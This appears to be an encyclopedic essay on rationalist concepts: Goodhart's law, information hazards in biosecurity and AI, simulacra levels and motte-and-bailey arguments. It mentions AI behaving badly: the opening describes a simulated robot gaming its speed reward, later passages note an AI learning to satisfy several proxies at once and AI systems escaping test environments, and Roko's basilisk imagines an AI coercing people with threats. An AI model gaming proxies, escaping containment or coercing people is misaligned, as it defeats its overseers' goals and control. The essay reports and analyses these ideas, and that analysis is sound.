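Goodhart described only a tendency, but TDWI (2026), a trade publication on data, treats his law as a certainty. Its example is a simulated robot that was rewarded for speed and learned to make itself very tall and fall over. It calls this "Goodhart's Law operating exactly as predicted", and adds that a model will always find ways to score well on an imperfect proxy without serving the goal. If every imperfect proxy failed under optimisation, training on human feedback could never have produced useful chatbots, since all reward models are imperfect. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the true score rose for a long way before further optimisation lowered it.

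Researchers have studied when optimising a proxy still serves the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising the proxy is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. Like Kwa and colleagues, they trace the difference to the tails of the error distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign case, in which the proxy becomes less and less informative about the goal, but the goal keeps rising.

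The example with equal amounts of value and noise is benign, because choosing high scorers still yields more valuable answers. Answers scoring above 4 have an average value of 2.2, and those scoring above 10 have an average value of just over 5. But the score becomes almost useless for ranking the top answers against one another. Its correlation with value is about 0.71 across all answers, 0.27 among those scoring above 4, and 0.13 among those scoring above 10. Strathern's sentence is therefore true when the score is used to rank the top answers, but not when it is used to select valuable ones.

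Selecting for high scores can be much worse than picking at random if the largest errors occur where the value is lowest. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the value averages 1 across all items and errors tend to be huge when the value is close to zero. With one choice of constants, items scoring above 100 have an average value of about 0.0001, roughly a ten-thousandth of what a random pick would average. Flattery could have this effect if the least useful answers flatter the most.

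These results make it possible to ask how large a metric's errors can become and whether the largest ones fall on the worst items, which is more precise than asking whether the metric will fail. This is hard to find out in practice, because people who could observe the goal directly wouldn't need a proxy. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest measuring the tails of proxies in real applications and combining several proxies for the same goal. Combining proxies helps if their errors are independent, but it helps much less against an AI that can learn to satisfy all of them at once.

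## Information hazards

Rationalists use the term "information hazard", or "infohazard", for a risk of harm from spreading true information. Nick Bostrom coined the term, and people who study biological risks and AI have since used it in arguments about what to publish.

### Bostrom's typology

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined the hazard as a risk from spreading "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The term is at least two years older, since Bostrom (2009) used the same title for a draft. He wanted to catalogue the ways in which the truth can hurt people, without judging how common or serious they are. He sorted them both by how the information travels and by the harm it does. It can travel in six ways:

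- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea. The mere demonstration that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it likelier that someone else will succeed in building one.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. If a country talks mostly about defending itself against viruses, an enemy may conclude that viruses are the weapon to work on.
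- A template hazard comes from an example that others copy, such as a bad role model.
- A signalling hazard comes from what an action reveals about a person. Serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, and the subject then goes unstudied.
- An evocation hazard comes from the manner of telling. A vivid description may set off reactions that a dry one would not.

The table gives one of his examples for each kind of harm.

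| Kind of harm | Example |
|---|---|
| From adversaries | A burglar learns when the owners will be home |
| To social organisation and markets | Customers learn their genetic risks but insurers don't, so mostly high-risk people buy cover and premiums climb |
| Through irrationality and error | People who see a high number on a wheel of fortune give higher estimates of the number of countries in Africa |
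| To valuable states and activities | A football fan hears the result before watching the recording |
| From information technology | A government database works as intended, and a later government uses it against its opponents |
| From development | Basic research in physics leads to nuclear weapons |

Information can do harm even if nobody wishes anyone ill. Bostrom imagines hundreds of rock fans driving to the Glastonbury festival who reach a junction with damaged signs. Each driver vaguely remembers the way, and each memory has a two in three chance of being right. If the first two cars turn left, the third driver should follow them even if he remembers the other road, because two memories outweigh one. Everyone behind him reasons the same way, so if the first two were wrong, which happens one time in nine, all the fans get lost. If thick fog hid the cars ahead, about two thirds of the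 fans would arrive, and the music would guide the rest. Bostrom's figure of one in nine is too low, because a later pair can still lead nearly everyone astray when the first two cars go different ways, which raises the chance to one in five.

Bostrom deliberately limited the definition to true information, leaving out misinformation because many of the ways falsehoods hurt people are obvious. The definition partly covers trade secrets. A firm that loses one suffers what he calls an intellectual property hazard, but its rivals gain and its customers may gain too.

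Security classification and responsible disclosure are older practices for controlling information. Governments classify documents by law, and sometimes classify ones that are merely embarrassing. Under responsible disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker first and publishes after the maker has had time to fix it. The term "information hazard" refers to a risk that may justify such practices, but it doesn't specify a response. Bostrom thought the best response was often to do nothing, because information has such large benefits. Other responses include studying a subject less, presenting it differently, or releasing more information, since partial information can be more dangerous than complete information.

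### Roko's basilisk

On internet forums, "infohazard" often means, more narrowly, an idea that hurts whoever learns it. The Alignment Forum's entry on the term illustrates the broader sense with a dangerous formula and the narrower one with an idea that "causes great mental harm". The narrower sense probably owes much to an episode on LessWrong.

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument about an otherwise benevolent future superintelligence. Such an AI would want to have existed sooner, so it might punish people who had known that it could exist and had not helped to build it. Anyone who took the threat seriously would have a reason to help. A threat can't influence someone who doesn't know about it, so if the argument was right, people who had never heard of the idea were safe, and reading the post put the reader in danger.

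The argument is weak. Once the AI exists, punishing people can't change what they did, so it has a reason to carry out the threat only under some unusual theories of rational choice. There is also no reason to threaten someone who ignores such threats. But the idea had reportedly given one person nightmares. Yudkowsky deleted the post, rebuked Roko in capital letters and banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years. He later said that he had not believed the argument, but was appalled that someone would publicly post an idea they thought could harm readers, and worried that a stronger version of the argument might exist.

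Bostrom's paper describes the structure of the supposed threat, noting that nobody can blackmail an unaware target. He also lists a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which possessing information makes someone a target. If the argument is unsound, however, the basilisk isn't an information hazard of this kind, because the information isn't true, and the only harm is the distress of people who believe it.

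The ban made the idea famous. In 2014 Slate called it "the most terrifying thought experiment of all time", and many outsiders took the deletion as proof that LessWrong's members believed in it. Bostrom warned more generally that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire because "secrets have a special allure".

### The unilateralist's curse

Yudkowsky could delete a post because he ran the site. Usually nobody has such power, and anyone who knows a secret can publish it. Suppose ten well-meaning researchers know something that would do harm if published, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With twenty researchers, it is about 88%.

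*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) named the problem, and a journal published the argument in 2016 as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions. The winning bidder values the item most highly and so has probably overestimated its worth. Likewise, the researcher who publishes is the one most optimistic about the risks.

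As a remedy, Bostrom and his co-authors suggest a principle of conformity, under which people give weight to the group's judgement before acting alone. If the ten researchers vote and publish only when at least six are in favour, the chance of publishing by mistake falls from 65% to about one in 7,000.

Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem. If the information would do good, and each of ten researchers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there is a 65% chance that at least one blocks it. Voting also helps less when people tend to make the same mistakes. If the ten researchers always made the same mistakes, they would all be wrong 10% of the time, whether or not they voted.

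*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, points out that even the people who introduced the curse admitted that history doesn't clearly support conformity. Much of what people now call progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. This is a strong objection to conformity as a general rule, but it is weaker for dangerous information, because a researcher who waits can still publish later, while nobody can take back a publication.

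### Biosecurity

Biologists faced information hazards long before they had a term for them. In late 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave details out of papers on bird flu, but it changed its mind the following spring, and the journals published the papers. In 2013 researchers who reported a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no antitoxin worked against it. Later tests showed that an existing one did, and other laboratories might have discovered this sooner with full access.

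Gregory Lewis and colleagues discussed both cases in "Information Hazards in Biotechnology" (2019). They argued that biosecurity rules for controlling materials, such as stored germs, work poorly for information. They advised researchers to consider the hazard before starting a project, to ask how much the results would help well-meaning and malicious people, and to publish in whatever way most disadvantages the malicious ones. Anders Sandberg, who had helped to name the unilateralist's curse, co-wrote the paper and so brought the vocabulary of Bostrom's circle into another field.

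Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, used the term in the title of a 2018 paper and has since become its best-known advocate in biology. He opposes projects that try to identify which animal viruses could cause a pandemic, because a published list would help anyone who wanted to start a pandemic. Supporters reply that people can't prepare vaccines against viruses they haven't identified. Esvelt has also worked on SecureDNA, a system that checks orders for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences without revealing the list.

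Scientists made the opposite choice about mirror life. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists described the danger openly in the journal *Science* and urged people not to create such organisms. They accepted an attention hazard in return for a public debate, when building a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed which research to restrict, since mirror-image molecules that can't reproduce may make useful medicines.

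AI developers must also decide whether a model should learn everything in the published literature. In "Deep Ignorance" (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models knew much less about the subject, lost little of their other ability, and resisted extensive attempts to retrain them. This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download, because users can strip out safeguards that developers add later. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so filtering offers little protection if a model can search the web for that information.

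### Non-disclosure and staged release in AI

In November 2018 Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". He feared that ideas for making AI safe might also help people build dangerous AI sooner, which in Bostrom's terms is a development hazard. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to worry about whether each idea was safe to share. Two years later MIRI reported that this line of research had largely failed. Because the work was secret, outsiders couldn't spot its flaws earlier and could learn little from the failure.

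OpenAI tried a compromise in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model whose text was unusually fluent for its time. It released only a small version, citing the risk of misuse, and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. It published larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave some time to study the risks, but OpenAI could not control how much, because two young researchers had built and released their own copy of the full-size model in August.

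"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" (2021), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, uses Bostrom's term in a narrower sense. One of its six risk areas, information hazards, covers models that leak or infer true but sensitive information, such as a person's private data. Help with fraud or cyberattacks belongs to a separate area, malicious uses, although much of it would also fit Bostrom's definition. In an AI company's report, "information hazard" may therefore refer to leaked phone numbers, while a biosecurity specialist would expect something about weapons.

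### An experiment with 153 novices

If information alone made people dangerous, access to a chatbot that can answer biology questions well should make a beginner much more capable. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models, with their safety classifiers turned off. The participants were trained only in safety and the basics of using a chatbot.

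Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

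The result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A null result was therefore 64% likely if AI doubled the odds and about 95% likely if it made no difference. Someone who initially considered these two possibilities equally likely should now be about 60% confident that AI made no difference. If the alternative is a tripling, that confidence should be about 78%.

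The trial does suggest that beginners can do less with a data hazard because they lack practical skill, which is hard to pick up from text. Both groups said YouTube helped them more than any other resource, including any single AI model. But the trial did not test trained biologists or the much stronger models released since, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

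Publishing the trial also carried a risk, since it would reveal where beginners get stuck. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed this risk and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models.

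### Weaknesses in working encryption

Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on 2 December 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies didn't say which systems were affected, and the full details are still not public. They saw no immediate, widespread threat, but the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

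Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and said that questions about the secrecy were "for NSA". Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, gives the fullest account of the briefing. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had told the government promptly and were withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries.

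The secret had lasted for months. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies believed they could plausibly break the encryption with enough computing power, though they had not yet done so. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared China might steal it. It is unclear whether every company paused.

In Bostrom's terms, the agencies and the companies released the idea and withheld the data. The announcement shows every rival that searching for such weaknesses with AI is worthwhile, but without it, few organisations would have hurried to replace their encryption. Partial disclosure works unusually well here because the new standards rely on different mathematics, so an engineer can install them without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. This is close to what Lewis and colleagues recommended, which was to disclose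 information in ways that help defenders more than attackers.

Anthropic had made a different choice a few days earlier, when it published a theoretical quantum attack on some forms of lattice cryptography, the kind of mathematics the new standards rely on. It first showed the results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. The attack has no practical effect on today's systems and leaves the new standards intact, so publishing it let other cryptographers check and extend the work at little risk.

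Secrecy about the other weaknesses can only delay their discovery, because they are mathematical and anyone may find them. At least two companies already have. If five other groups each have a 15% chance of finding them in any given year, the arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse gives a 56% chance that at least one succeeds within a year, and a 96% chance within four years. Britain's deadline for moving its highest-priority systems to the new standards is the end of 2030, about four years away. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own deadline forward to the first half of 2027. The NSA says adversaries are already recording messages in the hope of reading them later, and faster replacement can't protect messages that have already been recorded.

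### The case against secrecy

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge a danger. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite gave three possible explanations for the December warnings: a new attack that ordinary computers could run, a better attack for quantum computers, or better error correction in quantum computers. He said that an efficient attack of the first kind would be fairly serious, but that no public information made any of the three more or less plausible. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, found that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

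The usual reply is that trusted outsiders can examine a secret on everyone's behalf, as the cryptographers did for Anthropic's lattice results. This works if the reviewers are independent and free to say that the danger is exaggerated. The December discoveries have had no publicly known review of this kind, so the public has to rely on governments and the companies that made the discoveries.

Status can also tempt people to keep secrets. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that among insiders "access to deeper secrets conveys higher status" and argued that openness in peacetime makes a country militarily stronger. The same temptation exists on forums, where someone who says "I can't explain, it's an infohazard" can get credit for an insight nobody can check. Such a claim deserves little weight unless the speaker will show the idea to someone both sides trust.

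Governments can also use secrecy to avoid scrutiny. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration has privately rejected or pulled back several AI models without explaining the secrecy. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he approves of the government's caution about encryption. *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the NSA is considering restricting the research itself. Anthropic and OpenAI oppose slowing legitimate work, arguing that this won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If they are right, restrictions would delay only the defenders who obey them.

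Secrets rarely last, but defenders of secrecy often need only a delay. A software maker can fix a flaw in a few months, and a government may be able to stockpile a vaccine in a few years. A delay is much less useful when nobody is using it to prepare. Bostrom saw a further harm of secrecy, which he classed as an information hazard. Convenient exceptions to the norm of telling the truth may weaken it, and this could be the best reason to defend openness even when a particular disclosure is harmful.

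This conflict is especially hard for people who warn the public about AI, because the most convincing evidence of a danger may be the least safe to publish. Someone who claims that AI could help terrorists make a virus can't safely prove it by publishing the instructions. Controlled trials partly resolve the conflict, because researchers can report how far people got with AI's help without revealing how they did it.

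## Simulacra levels and the reading of corporate and political speech

When the evidence for a danger is secret, the public has to decide how far to trust the people who describe it. Rationalists have a scale for this, called simulacra levels, which sorts statements by whether the speaker is trying to describe the world, steer the listener, show loyalty to a group or gain an advantage. They adapted it, with major changes, from a French theory about images.

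### Baudrillard's four phases

In 1981 the French theorist Jean Baudrillard published "Simulacra and Simulation", a book about how images come to replace the things they once depicted. *Simulacra and Simulations* (Baudrillard, 1988), an English version of part of it, lists four phases of the image. In the first, an image reflects a basic reality. In the second, it hides and distorts that reality. In the third, it hides the absence of any reality behind it, and in the fourth, it has no relation to reality.

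Baudrillard illustrates the step from distorting reality to hiding its absence with the iconoclasts, Christians who destroyed religious pictures. He argues that they could have lived with pictures that distorted God, but feared that the pictures hid the fact that there was no God. His modern example is Disneyland. People treat it as make-believe, which helps them believe that the rest of America is real, when in his view it has become just as artificial.

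Rationalists think people should compare the map with the territory. Baudrillard thought this had become impossible, and wrote that it was "no longer a question of either maps or territory".

### The rationalist version

The adaptation began in April 2019 with Hoffman's *Excerpts from a larger discussion about simulacra*, an exchange with Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher. Taylor had not read Baudrillard's book and worked from Wikipedia's summary. She interpreted the four phases as honesty, lies, bullshit and power games.

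Benjamin Hoffman applied simulacra levels to job titles. At first a company calls people managers because they manage. Then it gives the title as a perk, which helps the holders because outsiders still believe it. Later, interviewers learn to ignore titles like "Vice President of Sorting", but the holders still enjoy feeling like managers. In the end nobody expects titles to refer to anything, and a person who tells a good enough story can succeed. One reader objected that this last stage falls short of Baudrillard's fourth phase, which would need a title that couldn't describe any real job, such as "wizard wrangler".

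Hoffman developed the idea under his LessWrong username in *Simulacra and Subjectivity* (Benquo, 2020). An anonymous reader of that post supplied the now-standard example, "There's a lion across the river."

| Level | What the speaker means |
|---|---|
| 1. A report | There is a lion across the river |
| 2. A lie to steer the hearer | I don't want you to cross the river |
| 3. A badge of membership | I'm with the popular people, who are too cool to cross |
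| 4. A move made only for its effect | Opposing river crossings will win me undecided voters |

The badge and the move are easy to confuse. The same reader explained that someone showing a badge wants their side to win, while someone making a move wants to be on the winning side. The reader illustrated the move with an imaginary Soviet official who was a communist in the 1980s, a liberal democrat in the 1990s and a nationalist by the 2010s.

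Hoffman also noticed that a report sincerely describes the world and a badge sincerely expresses a loyalty. Lies exploit people's trust in reports, and moves exploit their trust in badges. Badges are therefore not always a corrupt form of speech. Much body language, for example, expresses a relationship and is not meant to describe anything.

The rationalists made two large changes to Baudrillard's scheme. He was writing about the images of a whole society, whereas the lion example classifies what one speaker is doing on one occasion. They also kept a reality that doesn't depend on what people say. The lion is either across the river or not, and Baudrillard's last phase leaves no room for such a fact. His list also omits group loyalty, which is central to the rationalists' third level.

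### One sentence on several levels

Zvi Mowshowitz did the most to turn the idea into a usable scale, in "Simulacra Levels and Their Interactions" (2020), written during the Covid-19 pandemic. Someone who said early that year that a pandemic was coming from China might have been passing on a fact, trying to get people to buy masks, trying to look like someone who listened to experts, or trying to avoid blame later.

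One sentence can do all of these things because speakers often have several purposes and listeners draw conclusions the speaker never intended. A person who truthfully reports a lion also discourages people from crossing and sounds like everyone else who warns about lions.

Mowshowitz also corrects the description of the second level as a lie. A person who wants to keep others from crossing might say "lion" without having looked. If there is a lion, the statement is true, but it still belongs to the second level because the speaker would have made it whether or not there was one.

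The scale also explains how a warning can fail. If villagers have learned to hear "There's a lion across the river" as a sign of group membership, someone who has just seen a lion has no obvious way to tell them. Any new wording soon becomes a sign of membership too. One reader suggested that the speaker first call the usual warners cowards, to show that this warning isn't a way of joining them.

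### "This is not a marketing stunt"

Jacob Coxon faced this problem when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely thought it could kill everyone before the decade was out, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a critical essay on the rationalists, Elon Musk called the whole thing a "psy-op", short for psychological operation, a military term for messages meant to manipulate people.

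Coxon's denial is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a real marketing stunt would probably include a denial too. Musk's label is also weak evidence, since he owns a competing AI company and had reasons to use it whether or not it was true. Better evidence has to come from what the speakers did and what they said when they had nothing to gain.

Read as a report, Coxon's sentence describes what AI developers believe, and the evidence for it is strong. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable AI, as writing that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Coxon added that executives tone down their language for the press but "express fear privately". If that is right, their public statements understate their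 fears, whereas marketing would exaggerate them.

The best test of whether developers are afraid would be private messages that executives wrote before the subject became news. Axios offers weaker evidence. Over several months, its journalists talked to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI and found them increasingly frightened, but people who talk to journalists know that they have an audience. None of this evidence shows that the developers' fear is justified, and Axios itself called the warnings impossible to validate.

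Critics read the sentence as an attempt to steer people. They say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. The launch was planned. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted anything, then gave interviews to several other outlets. A sincere person who wanted a large audience might have done the same.

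The shares Coxon gave up are better evidence, because a promoter would be much less likely than a sincere critic to give them up. If one in five sincere critics would leave before their shares vested, but only one in a hundred secret promoters of the company would, the likelihood ratio is 20. If the chance of a planned launch is 60% for a sincere critic and 80% for a promoter, the ratio for the launch is 0.75. Someone who started with even odds should then put the odds of sincerity at 15 to 1, or about 94%.

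This applies only to Coxon. Hubinger was still working at Anthropic weeks before its stock market listing, so the shares Coxon gave up are not evidence of Hubinger's motives. Axios reports that Coxon also still owned shares in OpenAI, though accusing a company of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise its share price. In the same interview, he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which someone who only wanted to frighten people would probably have left out.

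*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) comes closest to reading the sentence as a badge. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, describes Coxon as a long-time believer in AI doom who belonged to an organised ideological group before he joined either company. Goertzel accepts that the alarm was heartfelt but also sees it as part of the group's media strategy, so he reads the post on several levels at once. A shared background is weak evidence of insincerity, because people who come to believe that AI is dangerous tend to seek out others who agree. Coxon rejected the label, telling *Time* that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane" because the heads of the AI companies say similar things in public.

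Reading a statement as a move requires evidence that the speaker's position changes with what is advantageous. Musk's statements seem to fit this pattern better than Coxon's do. Musk had put P(doom) at up to 20%, yet he dismissed Coxon's warning, and about two days later he endorsed Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development. But a person could consistently believe that the danger is real, that one warning about it was staged, and that the industry should slow down, and three statements are too few to distinguish a move from a complicated opinion.

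### "China will win"

AI companies argue that regulation would hand victory to China, and listeners can read this argument in the same way. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race for AI would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had unlimited access to data while American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted works.

Read as a statement about the world, the claim is a forecast that depends on how much copyrighted works improve a model and on how close Chinese companies are in other respects. OpenAI could support the first point by training models with and without those works and publishing the difference in performance.

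OpenAI also had a reason to steer the government, because authors and newspapers were suing it over this practice. A useful test is whether a company mentions China only when a rule would cost it money. A company that truly feared losing to China should also support measures that would hurt Chinese competitors even if they hurt its own business, such as tighter limits on foreign customers.

Politicians make the argument too. The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson echoed President Trump after Trump rejected Amodei's plan as a gift to China. Repeating a leader's argument within days can signal group membership, but it can also reflect agreement. Stronger evidence of signaling would be Johnson repeating the argument after Trump had dropped it, or dropping it the same day Trump did.

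If people make the argument as a strategic move, we would expect them to abandon it when it stops being useful. Sam Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all supported Amodei's call to slow down, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any delay means defeat. But they may have changed their minds for good reasons. Amodei's plan also included seeking agreements with authoritarian governments, and someone who fears China can support a slowdown that China also has to observe.

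Some evidence suggests that people in the industry believe the argument. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead. Private fear is evidence of sincerity here, as it is for the warnings about extinction. Anyone who trusts Coxon's account of his colleagues' private fears about extinction should also accept his account of their fears about China, though sincere people can be wrong about either danger.

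### Dismissing a claim without checking it

The main objection to simulacra levels is that they let people dismiss any statement without finding out whether it is true. A reader can call Coxon's warning marketing, OpenAI's argument lobbying and Musk's reply rivalry without learning anything about AI or China. Baudrillard saw that such suspicion never has to stop. He wrote that "all the hypotheses of manipulation are reversible" and gave the example of a bombing in Italy, which might be the work of left-wing extremists, right-wing provocateurs or centrists who want to discredit both.

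LessWrong users raised similar problems in the comments on Benquo's post. One reviewer called the model guesswork about other people's motives, with little predictive power and few ways to prove it wrong. Another reader asked for a case where the levels had predicted anything better than the plain observation that people mix true beliefs, false beliefs and signals. Nobody in the thread gave one. A defender admitted the case for the model's explanatory power was weak, but thought people who keep meeting the same kinds of nonsense should want to know what produces them.

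People often do use the scale the way the objection describes, but they can avoid the error. A bad motive makes a statement uninformative, but it doesn't make it false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is very dangerous, and believes that a company would warn of the danger 90% of the time whether or not it was real. The likelihood ratio is 1, so their credence should still be 10% after the warning. A person who reasons "It's only marketing, so AI must be safe" has lowered their credence without any evidence.

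Motives also matter less the easier a claim is to check. If people can see across the river, they don't need to know why someone shouted "lion". Motives matter more for claims like Coxon's, where outsiders can't yet observe the danger and have to rely partly on testimony. Even then, listeners can examine the speaker's reasons, such as AI systems escaping from their test environments, and those reasons are equally good or bad no matter who gives them.

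### How far the scale has spread

Simulacra levels seem to be rarely used outside rationalist writing. Clearer Thinking's *Simulacra levels, moral mazes, and low-hanging fruit* (2023) brought them to a podcast audience, but the guest explaining them was Mowshowitz, himself a rationalist. People may use them elsewhere without being noticed. In the arguments about Coxon, though, critics accused him of hype or manipulation without any special vocabulary.

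The scale is also hard to learn. When a LessWrong editor featured Hoffman's 2020 post, he wrote that the idea had taken him weeks to grasp. People who use the scale also disagree about its fourth level. Mowshowitz thinks that people operating at that level largely lose the ability to plan. Others would define the level only as a willingness to lie about one's loyalties, and treat the loss of planning as a separate claim that needs testing.

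### Simulacra in language models

AI researchers often use the word "simulacra" for something unrelated to simulacra levels. "Simulators", a 2022 essay on LessWrong by a writer called janus, proposed that a language model trained to predict text is a simulator, and that the characters in the text it produces are simulacra. The same model can play a doctor, a pirate or a helpful assistant, so a character's opinions are not necessarily the model's.

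Murray Shanahan and colleagues took up this usage in "Role Play with Large Language Models" (*Nature*, 2023). They describe a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object. A person would have one object in mind from the start, but the chatbot only has to name something that fits its earlier answers, and it may name something else if the user regenerates the ending. At any point in the game, the model could still play several different characters, each thinking of a different object.

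"Generative Agents" (2023), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, used "simulacra" in its subtitle for 25 characters that a language model controlled in a simulated town. The researchers made one character want to hold a Valentine's Day party, and others passed on invitations, arranged to go together and turned up at the right time.

In this research, "simulacrum" means a character, whether honest or not. If a chatbot playing an explorer warns of a lion across the river, Shanahan would call the explorer a simulacrum. Hoffman's scale would instead apply to the warning, and only if someone had a purpose in giving it.

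## Motte-and-bailey, and conflict versus mistake

Rationalists have two more frames for arguments in which people distrust each other. In a motte-and-bailey, someone advances a bold version of a claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the challenger has gone. The second frame is conflict versus mistake. Mistake theorists see political disagreement as shared error that people can correct, while conflict theorists see it as a struggle between opposed interests. Scott Alexander popularized both frames but coined neither.

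### Shackel's castle

In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the manoeuvre after a type of medieval castle. The motte was a stone tower on a mound, safe but dark and damp. The bailey was the pleasant land around it, protected only by a ditch or similar barrier. When a serious enemy came, the lord withdrew to the tower, waited for the attackers to give up, and took the land back. In Shackel's comparison, the bailey is an exciting doctrine that its supporters can't easily defend, and the motte is a dull one that they can.

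Shackel's examples came from postmodernism. Michel Foucault wrote that "truth is already power", but also that people should understand truth as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel replaced "truth" with this definition in Foucault's text, the startling claims became ordinary remarks about institutions.

Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) brought the idea to a much larger audience and included examples from Alexander's own side. Some people say a technological singularity is certain, defining it as a time when technology becomes too strange to imagine, but otherwise use the word for an intelligence explosion, which is far less certain. Critics also accuse rationalists of promoting Bayesian statistics as "rationality", then, when challenged, defining rationality as whatever helps people achieve their goals.

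Alexander also described the opposite trick, weak-manning, which means attacking a real but unrepresentative opponent, such as the most foolish member of a movement. One side can make its position look more reasonable than it is while the other makes that position look sillier than it is, and each can accuse the other of misrepresenting it. Alexander's remedy, similar to Shackel's substitution, was for people to drop the disputed word and say what they mean by it.

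### Recognising a motte-and-bailey

In a 2014 post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, Shackel objected to calling the motte-and-bailey a fallacy or a kind of equivocation. Equivocation means using a word in two senses where the argument needs one. But a doctrine is a set of claims, and its supporters can move from a bold claim to a modest one without changing the meaning of any word.

A practical test is whether the same speaker returns to the bold claim without answering the challenge. The table applies this test to someone who has said that AI will almost certainly kill everyone.

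| What happens after a challenge | What it is |
|---|---|
| The speaker says "I only meant that it might" and never repeats the first claim | Clarification, or a change of mind |
| The speaker gives reasons and repeats the claim | Ordinary disagreement |
| Somebody else says "I only think that it might" | Two people with different views |
| The speaker shows that AI is an "existential risk" because it could waste humanity's potential, then concludes that everyone will die | Equivocation |
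| The speaker says "I only meant that it might", then tells the next audience that death is almost certain | Motte-and-bailey |

Shackel is stricter about groups. He thinks people who profess the same doctrine can share the blame, because some of them advance the bold claim under cover of others who defend the modest one. This is reasonable for an organisation that speaks as a single body, such as a company that tells investors one thing and regulators another. It is harder to apply to everyone who worries about AI, since their estimates of P(doom) range from a few per cent to over 99% and they often argue publicly with each other.

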